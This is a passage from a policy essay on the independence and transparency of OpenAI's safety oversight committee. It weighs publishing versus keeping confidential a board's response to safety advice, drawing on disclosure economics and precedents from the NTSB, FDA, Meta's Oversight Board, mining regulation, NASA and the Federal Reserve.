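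The coalition could look only at public evidence, and OpenAI may have assigned people to the SSC without announcing it, but Taylor's trial testimony suggests otherwise. Asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, he indicated that it did not, described it as a "grantmaking organization", and said that the business "ensures safety". The nonprofit would not be expected to run its own research laboratory, but its chair was describing safety as the job of the company it is supposed to supervise.

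A small staff could read the raw test results as well as the summary, interview the people who ran the tests, and track recommendations that management has not yet carried out. Without a staff, those jobs fall to directors with other careers. Kolter, the chair, runs a university department, and Christiano also advises the US government on AI. Both know far more about the technology than most directors do, so they are much harder to mislead in a meeting, but their expertise does not give them time to read test logs.

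OpenAI's agreement with California requires the business to supply the nonprofit with personnel and resources, free of charge, under a contract that the company has not published. This could solve the nonprofit's shortage of staff, but analysts on loan from the business would be checking the work of colleagues and managers they might later return to.

### The same people on both boards

In early September 2026, the nonprofit had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the board of the business. After Christiano's appointment, nine of the 11 directors sat on both boards, as the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* points out. If the SSC still has the four members OpenAI named in 2024, three of its five members now serve on both boards.

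Shareholders with two-thirds of the votes can remove directors of the business, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. A director who angered investors by stopping a profitable launch as a member of the SSC could therefore lose their seat on the business's board. The nonprofit's large shareholding makes such a vote hard to win, so the threat is probably weak, but any pressure it puts on directors favors allowing launches.

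Not For Private Gain also counted six of the ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. D'Angelo, for instance, runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major OpenAI customer. In CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a charity that had opposed the restructuring, complained of "a bazillion conflicts of interest." OpenAI did not answer the outlet's questions about how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

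Removing every shared director would still leave a conflict of interest. The nonprofit's stake in the business is worth close to $200 billion, and the nonprofit will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The coalition worries that this could bias the SSC towards speed. Members are allowed to consider only the mission when they decide on safety, but people who believe in their charity's work could easily persuade themselves that a larger endowment serves the mission.

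Fixing one of the critics' complaints could make another worse. Replacing the directors who sit on both boards with outsiders would make the SSC more independent but quite possibly less informed, because those directors hear about the business's plans early and often. That makes staffing the more urgent problem, because a committee of outsiders would depend even more on staff to gather information.

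### What a list of adopted advice leaves out

Suppose one committee makes five recommendations, another makes 20, and each committee's board adopts four. The first board accepted 80 percent of the advice and the second 20 percent, but if both publish only what they adopted, the public sees four recommendations from each committee.

A reader who thought the two cases equally likely before reading the list should still think so afterward, since either board would have published it. The reader's best guess is that the board rejected 8.5 recommendations, the average of one and 16, which is wrong for both boards. The list can show that the board took some action, and its details may be valuable, but it contains no information about how often the board rejects recommendations.

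The missing recommendations are also unlikely to be a random sample. A board is more likely to reject advice to delay a major model by three months, which would lose revenue, than advice to hold more briefings or study an information-sharing scheme, which costs little. Four adopted recommendations out of 20 could therefore represent much less than a fifth of what the committee thought important.

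When he joined the SSC, Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot apply that test to how the board handles advice when they don't know what the advice was.

### Why silence gives so little away

Economists have a well-known argument that selective publication should not work. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), considered a seller who knows how good a product is. The seller can prove its quality at no cost or say nothing, but can't lie. Buyers assume that a silent seller's product is about average for silent sellers, so any seller with a better one gains by proving it. Once those sellers have spoken, the average among the silent ones falls, and the best of them gain by speaking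 too. This continues until every seller except the worst has a reason to speak. Economists call this unravelling.

If voluntary disclosure worked for safety advice, a board that had adopted nearly all of its safety committee's recommendations would publish the total number it received to prove it. Readers would take a missing total as a sign that the board had rejected many of them.

Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the process can stop when outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. If managers with no news can't prove that they have none, a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them. Readers of a safety update are in the same position as these outsiders when they don't know whether the committee made any recommendations beyond the published ones.

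A small example shows both results. Imagine 100 companies that each publish four recommendations their boards adopted. At 60 of them, the committee made only those four. At the other 40, it made a fifth, which the board rejected. Outsiders score each board from 0 to 100 on how well it handled advice. They would give 80 to a board they knew had rejected nothing. Of the boards that rejected a recommendation, ten had an excellent reason (worth 90), ten a fair one (70), ten a weak one (40) and ten none at all (0). Each of these 40 boards can either publish the fifth recommendation with its true reason or keep quiet. Outsiders know these proportions but not which group each company is in.

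If no board published its reasons, each would get the average score, 68. Boards with excellent or fair reasons can score higher by publishing them, so they do. The average for the 80 boards that are still silent drops to 65, and the process stops there. A board with a weak reason would fall from 65 to 40 by publishing it.

If every company also had to publish the number of recommendations its committee made, the 60 boards that rejected nothing would report four and score 80. The other 40 would report five, and everyone could see that one was missing. If all 40 stayed quiet, they would average 50, so the boards with excellent and fair reasons would publish. The remaining 20 would average 20, so those with weak reasons would publish too, and any board that still stayed quiet would score zero.

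| Boards | What the board did with a fifth recommendation | Score without the number | Score with the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | There was none | 65 | 80 |
| 10 | Rejected it for an excellent reason | 90, publishes | 90, publishes |
| 10 | Rejected it for a fair reason | 70, publishes | 70, publishes |
| 10 | Rejected it for a weak reason | 65, silent | 40, publishes |
| 10 | Rejected it for no reason | 65, silent | 0, silent |

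Publishing the number of recommendations a board rejected reveals nothing about any model or security weakness, but it stops the board from hiding those rejections. Boards that rejected nothing gain the most, because outsiders can then tell them apart from boards that rejected advice.

In practice it would restore only part of the pressure. Explaining a rejection can do harm, for example by revealing a weakness that an attacker could use. If a board counts that harm as a loss of 25 points, then without the number no board explains its rejections, because even an excellent reason scores only 65 after the deduction, while silence scores 68. With the number, boards with excellent or fair reasons still publish them. Boards with weak reasons now stay silent, as do those with none, and both score 20, far below the 65 or more that silence scored before.

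A company could also manipulate the count. It could press the committee to merge six recommendations into one, or to give its most awkward advice over the phone. The number would be more credible if the committee's chair, rather than the company's communications staff, signed it. Readers would also have to be suspicious enough about what the company withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, 2021) found in a laboratory experiment that people receiving information were not sceptical enough about what others had withheld.

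OpenAI's failure to give a total in 2024 is therefore weak evidence that its board rejected anything. The directors may never have thought to give one.

### What defenders can answer

Defenders of the arrangement can point first to Kolter and Christiano, who only observe the business's board. This answers the complaint about overlapping boards well, at least for those two members. It answers the concern about information less well, because an observer hears what executives have decided to tell the directors.

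A committee that can veto a release can respond to an incomplete report by refusing to clear the model until someone answers its questions, whereas an adviser can only complain. Executives with a launch date to meet would have good reason to answer quickly. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told CalMatters that under the deal, the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role", though he wanted to see who its members would be and how active they became. The committee has the most leverage just before a launch and much less during testing.

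The reply critics find hardest to dismiss is that a good committee rarely needs a formal vote. Executives who expect the SSC to block a model will fix it before they ask for approval. Kolter testified that requests for more data had held up several models, apart from the committee's formal requests for delay. A count of recommendations might have missed all of those data-related delays. On this view, a short list of adopted advice could mean the committee had settled most problems earlier.

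That may well be true, and Not For Private Gain itself called Kolter's evidence encouraging. But the committee could end up making few formal recommendations either because executives feared it or because they ignored it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what the committee asked for, when, and what the company changed as a result.

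## The case for publishing the advice

Publishing the committee's advice, along with the company's answers, would give outsiders much of that information. They could compare what the committee recommended with what the company did. Supporters of publication also expect a company to take advice more seriously when it knows outsiders will make the comparison.

### Who would use it

In the earlier example, the committee advised a two-month delay and lost the vote. If its advice and the company's reasons were public, the employees who found the failed safeguards could see whether their warning was passed on accurately. Investors could ask about the risk before it caused a loss, without making a legal demand for the minutes. The California attorney general's staff would know better what to ask in their quarterly sessions with OpenAI's managers. Rival developers could test their own models for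 the same failure.

An adviser without a veto, such as OpenAI's management-level Safety Advisory Group, has the most to gain from publication. If leadership had to publish its reasons for overruling the group, it would need reasons that specialists could take seriously, and it might decide that some overrides were not worth defending.

Publishing the advice only works if organisations do more than politely refuse it. Transport, medicine and social media all have advisers who publish their advice, and mining has had a natural experiment on the effects of publicity.

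### Accident investigators who cannot give orders

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It can't compel anyone to follow its recommendations, but it publishes all of them. The law requires the Secretary of Transportation to answer those addressed to the department in writing within 90 days, with reasons for any refusal. The NTSB then tracks each recommendation until it closes the file, usually several years later. This is the oldest and most complete example of published advice with a required reply among the arrangements considered here.

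According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the acceptance rate was 82.2 percent in 2008 and had stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent since 1988. The rate varies so little that each figure probably covers all recommendations to date, so a bad year would barely change it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and receives NTSB recommendations, reports a similar figure. An FAA fact sheet quoted by the aviation journalist Dan Pimentel puts agreement on a course of action at about 80 percent.

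The NTSB's way of counting is fairly generous. In January 2009, it published a table of the 1,237 recommendations it had sent to the US Coast Guard, with an acceptance rate of 72.57 percent. Calculating exactly that rate involves counting as accepted 22 unfinished recommendations on which the NTSB found the Coast Guard's response acceptable so far. It also involves leaving out 114 recommendations that the NTSB had reconsidered, replaced or dropped as no longer applicable, or that the Coast Guard had not yet answered. Other reasonable methods give lower rates.

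| What counts as accepted | Number accepted | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished work, plus acceptable responses so far | 815 | 1,123 with a verdict | 72.6% |
| Finished work only, including acceptable alternatives | 793 | 1,237 issued | 64.1% |
| Finished work that did what the NTSB asked, or more | 642 | 1,237 issued | 51.9% |

Even the lowest rate is respectable for an adviser with no power to give orders. But the NTSB closed 304 of the recommendations, about a quarter, because it found the Coast Guard's response unacceptable.

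One of the longest refusals concerns child restraints on aircraft. US airlines let children under two travel on an adult's lap. In July 1989 a United Airlines jet with four such children on board crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and one of them died. The NTSB recommended in 1990 that the FAA require proper restraints for infants, and it repeated the recommendation over the following years. The FAA gave its final refusal in 2005. It argued that some families who had to buy an extra ticket would drive instead, and that driving is so much more dangerous that the rule would increase deaths overall.

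Publication didn't change that decision, but it produced a reason that other people could test. Thomas Newman and two fellow paediatric researchers had already done so in 2003. They estimated that the rule would cause more deaths than it prevented if more than about 5 to 10 percent of the families switched to driving. The NTSB still disagreed with the FAA, and anyone could read both sides. A safety committee whose advice was rejected this way would have been treated fairly.

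Other refusals look much worse in hindsight. In 1970, the NTSB first recommended automatic systems to prevent train collisions. Congress did not require them until 2008, a month after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people. When the crash prompted Congress to act, the NTSB's recommendation gave it a remedy that experts had already worked out.

The NTSB's record shows that public advice can have a high acceptance rate without legal force. Nobody knows how much of that rate is due to publicity, because the NTSB has no comparable set of confidential recommendations to check against.

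### Public votes on medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new drugs. In difficult cases it can consult a committee of outside experts, who normally meet in public and vote on questions the agency has written. The FDA doesn't have to follow the vote, but when the vote is public, people can see when the agency decides differently.

*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval et al., 2023) covers 409 meetings of drug committees between 2010 and 2021. The FDA's actions matched the committees' votes 88 percent of the time. The agency granted approval after 97 percent of the votes in favour of a new drug, but withheld it after only 67 percent of the votes against one.

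That makes the FDA look more lenient than its advisers. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found the opposite for 2008 to 2015. The FDA disagreed with its committees 22 percent of the time, and in about three-quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the FDA often turns a drug down, asks for more data and approves it later. Researchers who follow the drugs for longer will count fewer refusals after a favourable vote and more approvals after an unfavourable one.

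Neither study can show that publicity caused the agreement. The committee and the agency read the same trial results, and they would presumably agree about most drugs even if the advice were private. The direction of their disagreements is also a poor guide to how AI companies would behave. The FDA earns nothing from sales of the drugs it approves, whereas a company that overrules its safety committee will usually do so to release a product it wants to sell.

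The approval of Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, better shows what a public vote can do after the advice is rejected. In November 2020, ten of the 11 members of the FDA's advisory committee voted that the main trial was not adequate evidence that the drug worked, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved it the following June. Three members resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, who called it possibly the worst approval decision he could remember. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, then refused to pay for the drug outside clinical trials, and its maker discontinued it in 2024. Medicare made its own assessment of the evidence, so the vote doesn't fully explain its refusal. But because the vote was public, every insurer and doctor in the country could see that the FDA's own experts were unconvinced.

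Kesselheim and his co-authors later reviewed the new drugs approved between 2010 and 2021. According to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee* (2022), they found that the FDA approved about one new drug a year against a committee's vote. They also found that the share of newly approved drugs for which the agency had convened a committee fell from 55 percent in 2010 to 6 percent in 2021.

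The reason isn't clear from the figures. But an organisation that chooses when to ask for advice can avoid publicly disagreeing with its advisers by not asking, and it would have more reason to do this if disagreements became more embarrassing. The FDA also writes the questions, and the review found their wording inconsistent. An AI company that agreed to publish its committee's advice could avoid disagreement either by not asking or by controlling how the questions were worded, unless the committee had a standing right to review every major model and choose its own questions.

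### Two counts of Meta's promises

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created the Oversight Board in 2020 to review its decisions about what users may post. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta can decline the Board's policy recommendations, but it has to answer each one publicly within 60 days. Its answers fall into five categories: implementing fully, implementing in part, assessing feasibility, work it already does, and no further action.

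Anyone can therefore look up a refusal. In May 2026, for example, Meta declined to write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content. It is harder to find out how often Meta follows the advice, because the company and the Board count differently. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the figure at 80 percent of the 326 recommendations Meta had answered by the end of 2025. That share includes every recommendation that Meta had committed to implement or whose feasibility it had agreed to explore.

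The Board asks for proof. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status of 315 recommendations on 18 August 2025.

| Status, as judged by the Oversight Board | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published evidence shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published evidence shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this, or already did, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
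| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left the recommendation out of its reply or changed its meaning | 26 | 8% |

Meta had followed 19 percent of the advice by the strictest reading, or 34 percent if partial compliance counts. The Board's headline figure was 74 percent because it included work in progress and claims without proof, though the first four rows add up to 77 percent. Both organisations therefore advertise a figure more than twice what the evidence supports, although some of the work in progress will no doubt be finished.

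A company's reply that it is assessing feasibility can hide a long delay. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the Board later asked it to remove the word "transgenderism" from them. Meta replied on 20 June 2025 that it was assessing feasibility, and its list of recommendations still gave that answer in August 2026, more than 13 months later. It is hard to see why assessing the deletion of one word would take over a year, yet Meta's method counts such a reply towards the 80 percent.

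The Board learned from experience to ask for proof. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024), written by members of its staff, describes how in the first year they merely noted whether Meta said it agreed. Some of Meta's replies answered a different request from the one the Board had made. When the Board asked for a report on how the company had enforced its rules during the pandemic, Meta promised to "continue to look for ways to communicate" its work against COVID-19 misinformation. OpenAI's 2024 promise to "look for more ways" to explain its safety work is almost identical. People outside Meta could compare its reply with the request and see that they did not match, and the Board got the misunderstanding corrected. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare its promise with the recommendation it answered.

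The Board now makes one request at a time and tells Meta what evidence would show that the work is complete. It could verify full or partial implementation of 27 percent of all its recommendations in December 2023 and 34 percent in August 2025, a slow improvement.

Meta funds the Board through a trust, but even Douek (2024), who is sceptical of the project overall, concludes in *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* that the Board has achieved meaningful independence and some meaningful reforms. The Board seems to have much less influence over Meta's largest decisions. It called the January 2025 changes, which included ending Meta's fact-checking programme in the United States, hasty and a departure from the company's normal procedure.

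An AI company that copied this arrangement would have to change the deadline. Sixty days is reasonable for advice about internal procedures, but if the advice is to delay a launch, the model could be in use for weeks before a reply is due. In that case, the company would need to reply before the release.

### Easy advice and real effects

Acceptance rates also depend on what the adviser asks for. Shiffman and colleagues found that Meta most often demonstrably carried out recommendations to change its published rules or give the public more information. Recommendations about enforcement, which require engineers to rebuild systems, made up nearly half of those still in progress. In an appendix to its report for the second half of 2025, Meta similarly listed eight of 16 transparency recommendations as complete, but only 13 of the 73 about policy and enforcement.

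If a safety committee asked for nine briefings and one delayed launch, and got only the briefings, its acceptance rate would be 90 percent. The committee might also start leaving out difficult requests, since being refused in public makes an adviser look weak. Outsiders would therefore probably learn more from the full text of a few refused recommendations than from any percentage.

Accepted advice can also achieve nothing. The NTSB acknowledges that it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. Its acceptance rate measures what recipients did, and is weak evidence of how many accidents the recommendations prevented.

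The Oversight Board has tried to measure the effects of its advice, with mixed success. On its advice, Meta ended its near-total ban on posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous. The Board's data team found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word was 19.5 percent higher in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. The new rule may well have caused the increase, but people might have used the word more in the later period anyway because of events in the Middle East. To separate the two explanations, the team would have needed a similar group of posts that the change did not affect.

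### Publicity without new information

Researchers had such a comparison group when the United States changed what mining companies must tell investors. In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. If an inspector finds an imminent danger, a US company must also file a special notice within four business days.

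Unusually, the rule revealed nothing new. The government's mine safety agency had published each mine's inspections, violations and injuries on its website since 2000. Few people looked at the site, and assembling a company's whole record from it took some work. Any effect of the rule would therefore have to come from putting old information in front of more people.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compares how mines changed after the law took effect, depending on whether their owners were registered with the SEC and so had to follow the rule. As an invented example, suppose injury rates fell by 20 percent at the mines under the rule and by 8 percent at the others. Without the rule, rates at the first group would probably have fallen by 8 percent too. They ended up 13 percent below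 that level (0.80 divided by 0.92 is 0.87), and the researchers would attribute that 13 percent to the rule.

Injuries fell by 13 percent relative to the comparison group. Citations for safety violations, measured per hour of inspection, fell by 11 percent. The researchers found no rise in citations for minor violations, which companies don't have to report. This suggests that inspectors had not started to write up serious violations as minor ones.

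The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the rule. Christensen and colleagues found no significant difference in their trends from 2000 to mid-2010. They also found no difference in how the groups responded to a 2006 mine safety law, which followed other fatal accidents but applied to every mine. This makes it less likely that the larger companies were simply responding more strongly to public anger about Upper Big Branch.

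Investors seem to have been one source of the pressure. After a company filed a notice of imminent danger, its share price fell by 0.41 percent on average. Mutual funds, especially those that advertise socially responsible investment, reduced their holdings in quarters with such notices. The reaction was stronger when a danger appeared in a company's filing as well as on the agency's website.

Coal mines under the rule produced less per hour of work, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 percent of revenue. A company's directors could reasonably worry about that, although most people would consider it a small cost for a 13 percent fall in injuries.

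This is by far the best evidence that publicity itself changes behaviour, because the NTSB, FDA and Meta figures have no comparison group. It also suggests that where a company publishes matters nearly as much as whether it does. A safety committee's advice would probably have more effect in the annual report that OpenAI has promised to California than on a web page few people visit.

But the mine owners published facts about violations that government inspectors had collected, in a form that the law prescribed. A committee's advice is a judgement, and it is hard to compare across companies. A company without publicly traded shares would also face less of the pressure that share prices and mutual funds put on the mine owners. The study supports compulsory, regular disclosure more strongly than occasional updates that a company writes about itself.

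### The warnings before Columbia

NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is the hardest case for supporters of publication. Congress created it in 1968, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts during a test on the launch pad. The panel could only advise, but its annual reports were public and reprinted NASA's replies to the previous year's recommendations, so it had most of what supporters of publication ask for.

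In its report for 2001, the panel warned that tight budgets were leading NASA to postpone safety improvements to the space shuttle and repairs to ageing ground equipment. Richard Blomberg, who had just stepped down as chair, told a House subcommittee in April 2002 that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died. Critics called the panel ineffective, and in September all nine members resigned.

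The case is a little less damning than it first seems. Blomberg was concerned about flights some years off. Columbia was destroyed because a piece of insulating foam broke away during launch and hit the left wing, a danger the panel had not singled out. NASA could have accepted every recommendation in the report and still lost the shuttle. A public warning is much easier to act on, and ignoring it is much harder to excuse, when it names a particular fault and launch.

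Still, the panel publicly and correctly warned that safety was getting worse, and little changed. NASA already knew about the problems and did not have the money to fix them all. Congress could have provided the money, and it had heard Blomberg in person. Publicity puts pressure on people who would be embarrassed if their conduct were compared with the advice, but here responsibility was spread so widely that nobody in particular had to be embarrassed.

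NASA also controlled who sat on the panel. After the accident, the *New York Times* reported that the agency had removed five of the nine members in 2001, and that some of them believed it wanted to silence their criticism. NASA said it had changed the panel's charter to bring in younger members with newer skills. OpenAI's leadership has similar control because it appoints the Safety Advisory Group. If the group's advice became public, leadership could replace its most critical members without overruling any of its recommendations.

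NASA appointed a new panel within months. In 2005 Congress required the panel to report every year to Congress as well as to NASA's administrator, and to assess whether the agency was carrying out the recommendations of the Columbia investigation.

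## The case for keeping the advice confidential

A warning about an AI model may show an attacker where the safeguards are weak, whereas nobody could have used the NASA panel's warnings about ageing ground equipment to hurt anyone. Companies also have reason to keep even harmless advice private, because publishing it can weaken their position in court and may change what advisers are willing to say.

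### Secrets and lawsuits

In the earlier example, the committee learned that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in long conversations. If the company published the committee's advice immediately, anyone who wanted such help would know to keep the conversation going. Rival models might have the same weakness, so even a company that had fixed its own model would have a reason to delay publication.

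*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes a "third-party rationale" for secrecy, which is that information meant for voters or shareholders also reaches people who will use it against them. This is a very strong reason to withhold a method of getting around a safeguard. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the mere fact that a committee recommended a delay, and it hardly applies to advice about staffing or briefings.

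The legal argument is more mixed. A company can normally withhold its lawyers' advice from an opponent in court, but it generally loses that privilege if it publishes the advice. Most safety recommendations aren't legal advice, though, and a company could release the committee's recommendation without the lawyers' memo. Directors probably worry more that victims would quote a published warning as proof that the company knew of the danger. Victims could often obtain the warning anyway after suing, but publication would help them decide whether to sue.

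Congress addressed this problem for accident investigators by barring the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, although the investigators' purely factual reports are allowed. An AI company can't give itself the same protection, and a legislature that granted it would take useful evidence away from victims.

### Why experts hide their disagreements

In 1974 the US Supreme Court considered whether President Nixon could withhold the Watergate tapes. It reasoned that people who expect their remarks to be published "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances". The court accepted that presidents may keep some conversations secret for this reason, but still ordered Nixon to hand over the tapes because they were needed for a criminal trial.

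Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, explain why a committee might present a united front once it has decided. Its members want to make the right decision and to look well informed. Able experts tend to see the truth and therefore to agree, so a public split suggests that at least one member is not very able.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) models a committee of three. For example, suppose half of all experts are able and always judge correctly, while the other half guess, and no expert knows which kind he or she is. The members start out sceptical of a change, and the evidence justifies it only if all three come to favour it. If they make the change, outsiders infer that all three agreed and put the chance that any one member is able at 64 percent. If they don't, outsiders infer that the members may have disagreed and put that chance at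 46 percent. Members who care enough about appearing able will sometimes make the change when only two of them favour it.

The tendency of closed meetings to favor unconventional decisions is also an argument against secrecy. At a company that normally releases models on schedule, the unconventional decision is a delay, so a private committee might recommend delays slightly too often. If the company instead treated each release as an exception, the committee might be too willing to recommend release.

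Publishing the debate would remove the distortion, since outsiders would see any split for themselves. But members could respond by settling their differences privately and then staging their agreement in the official meeting. Outsiders would still not see the split, and if some members missed the private discussion, the others might decide with less information than they would have had in a closed meeting.

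### A member with doubts

Prat studied a single adviser whose reputation depends on what outsiders can observe. His numerical example is easy to apply to a safety committee. Suppose half of the models under review are safe and the other half are dangerous. Half of the reviewers are able and always recognise a safe model, while the rest are weak and call a safe model dangerous half the time. Because the dangers are new, both kinds of reviewer catch only half of the dangerous models. Again, no reviewer knows which kind he or she is.

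One member studies the test results and doubts that a model is safe. On these assumptions, she is right two times out of three. She knows that the company will publish the minutes with names and that everyone will eventually learn whether the model was dangerous. The table gives the chance, in percent, that outsiders would then give to her being able if they assumed she had said what she believed.

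| What she says | Model proves safe | Model proves dangerous | Average, given her doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| Approves | 67 | 50 | 56 |

When advice is public, a committee member who objects to a model that proves safe ruins her reputation, because only weak reviewers raise false alarms. If the model proves dangerous, approving it hurts her reputation no more than objecting would have, because able reviewers miss new dangers as often as weak ones. Members with doubts therefore all approve. Their advice is right half the time, whereas honest advice would have been right 62.5 percent of the time, and outsiders can no longer tell which reviewers are able.

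If outsiders learn only whether her advice proved right, and not what she advised, they rate her 60 when she was right and 40 when she was wrong. Her average rating is then 53 if she objects and 47 if she approves, so she objects. Revealing an adviser's actions can therefore do harm in cases where revealing only the results does not.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions. In Prat's model, publishing the advice does harm only when one opinion makes the speaker look much more able than the other would. If able reviewers caught at least three-quarters of the dangerous models, a reviewer with doubts would say so, and publication would help outsiders identify the able ones. If people instead admired reviewers mainly for spotting danger, publication might lead members to issue warnings they didn't believe.

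Results are also harder to reveal in practice than in the theoretical model. If the committee stops a release, nobody may ever learn whether the AI model would have done harm. Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that revealing results can backfire when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. A reviewer who sees a 10 percent chance that an AI model will cause mass deaths will probably be proved right if she approves it, even though that risk is ample reason to delay it.

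### The Federal Reserve's tapes

The best evidence on candour comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. *The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) compared what members said in meetings with how they voted. In discussion, they disagreed about the short-term interest rate roughly 30 percent of the time, but the official dissent rate was only 7.5 percent. The votes were public, so members were probably presenting a united front.

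Staff had taped the Federal Open Market Committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, while the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had kept transcripts. Alan Greenspan, the chair, had told Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed nevertheless agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they knew the transcripts would be published.

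In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings between 1989 and 1997. Greenspan would propose a rate, and the other members would respond in turn. After the Fed agreed in 1993 to publish transcripts of the meetings, members were less likely to voice disagreement with him, even when the researchers allowed for the state of the economy and the Fed's inflation forecasts. Their votes, which had been public all along, showed no such change. That makes it more likely that publication changed what members said aloud, and less likely that they had come to agree with Greenspan.

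Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, were not persuaded. They pointed out that the fall in disagreement was small, that new members were more moderate, and that Greenspan might have worked harder to win agreement. They also searched every transcript from 1978 to 2007 for words associated with reasoning. The share of sentences containing such words rose from 14.3 percent before the change to 18.6 percent after it, but most of the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987. After controlling for leadership and other factors, they found that publication had no significant effect. This is good evidence that members kept giving reasons, but word counts can't reveal objections that members chose not to raise.

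Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, looked for benefits as well as costs of publication. They reasoned that publication should affect newer members most, because those members have more to gain or lose from what outsiders think of them. Veterans at the same meetings served as the comparison group. The researchers used software that sorts words into topics, and they studied the discussion of the economy separately from the discussion of interest rates. Members prepare for the first over several weeks, but in the second they have to react to the chair's proposal.

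The table gives the estimated change for a new member relative to a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before publication.

| | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | Up 48% | Up 78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | Down 34% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | Down 52% |
| Choice of topics | Less like their colleagues' | Somewhat more like their colleagues' |

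New members seem to have prepared better and then taken less part in the argument. Hansen and colleagues also estimated from the topics that new members had become less likely to dissent. But when they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of disagreement, the difference between new members and veterans was not statistically significant. They found almost no effects when they repeated the analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990, which suggests that the two groups' behavior was not already diverging.

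Hansen and colleagues weighed preparation against conformity by measuring influence, meaning how well the topics one member raised predicted what others discussed later. New members had more influence after 1993, including on Greenspan. The researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity, but they did not claim that interest rate decisions had improved.

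That balance might be worse for a safety committee. The Fed decides on interest rates eight times a year and can correct a mistake at the next meeting. A safety committee may have only one chance to object to a launch, so one withheld objection could outweigh the benefits of careful preparation. On the other hand, the Fed published every word with the speaker's name attached, and hardly anyone proposes that for AI companies. Established experts would also have less to fear from publication than employees appointed by their leaders for a year at a time, like the members of OpenAI's management-level Safety Advisory Group.

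### Private advice in clinical trials

Medicine has a system for giving advice that depends on confidentiality and works well. In a large drug trial, patients and their doctors usually don't know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. A data monitoring board of independent experts sees each group's results as they come in and advises the sponsor, usually a drug company, to continue, change or stop the trial. While the trial runs, the board normally gives no reasons beyond those the sponsor needs to act on the advice.

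The secrecy protects the trial. Early results are often misleading, and if patients heard that the drug seemed to help, those who suspected they were on the placebo might drop out. The trial might then never show whether the drug works.

In December 2006, the board overseeing a trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug Pfizer expected to be a major product, found that 82 patients taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the comparison group. The board advised Pfizer to stop the trial, and the company announced within a day that it had done so. Pfizer did not need public pressure to comply, but it could not have gained much by refusing, because regulators would have seen the deaths when it applied for approval.

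A monitoring board's confidentiality is also temporary. The results come out when the trial ends, and the sponsor writes down in advance what the trial will measure and usually when the board should consider stopping it. An AI company that cited these boards as a precedent would have to accept those conditions too.

The boards can also object when a company misdescribes the evidence. In March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in an American trial. The monitoring board told the company and US health officials that the figure might rest on outdated data, and the officials made its concern public within a day. AstraZeneca soon issued a slightly lower figure of 76 percent. The episode shows that a confidential adviser can get a company's public summary corrected. A safety committee whose advice reaches the public only through the company's own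 announcements would need a similar way to alert officials outside the company.

### Two advisers to the nuclear industry

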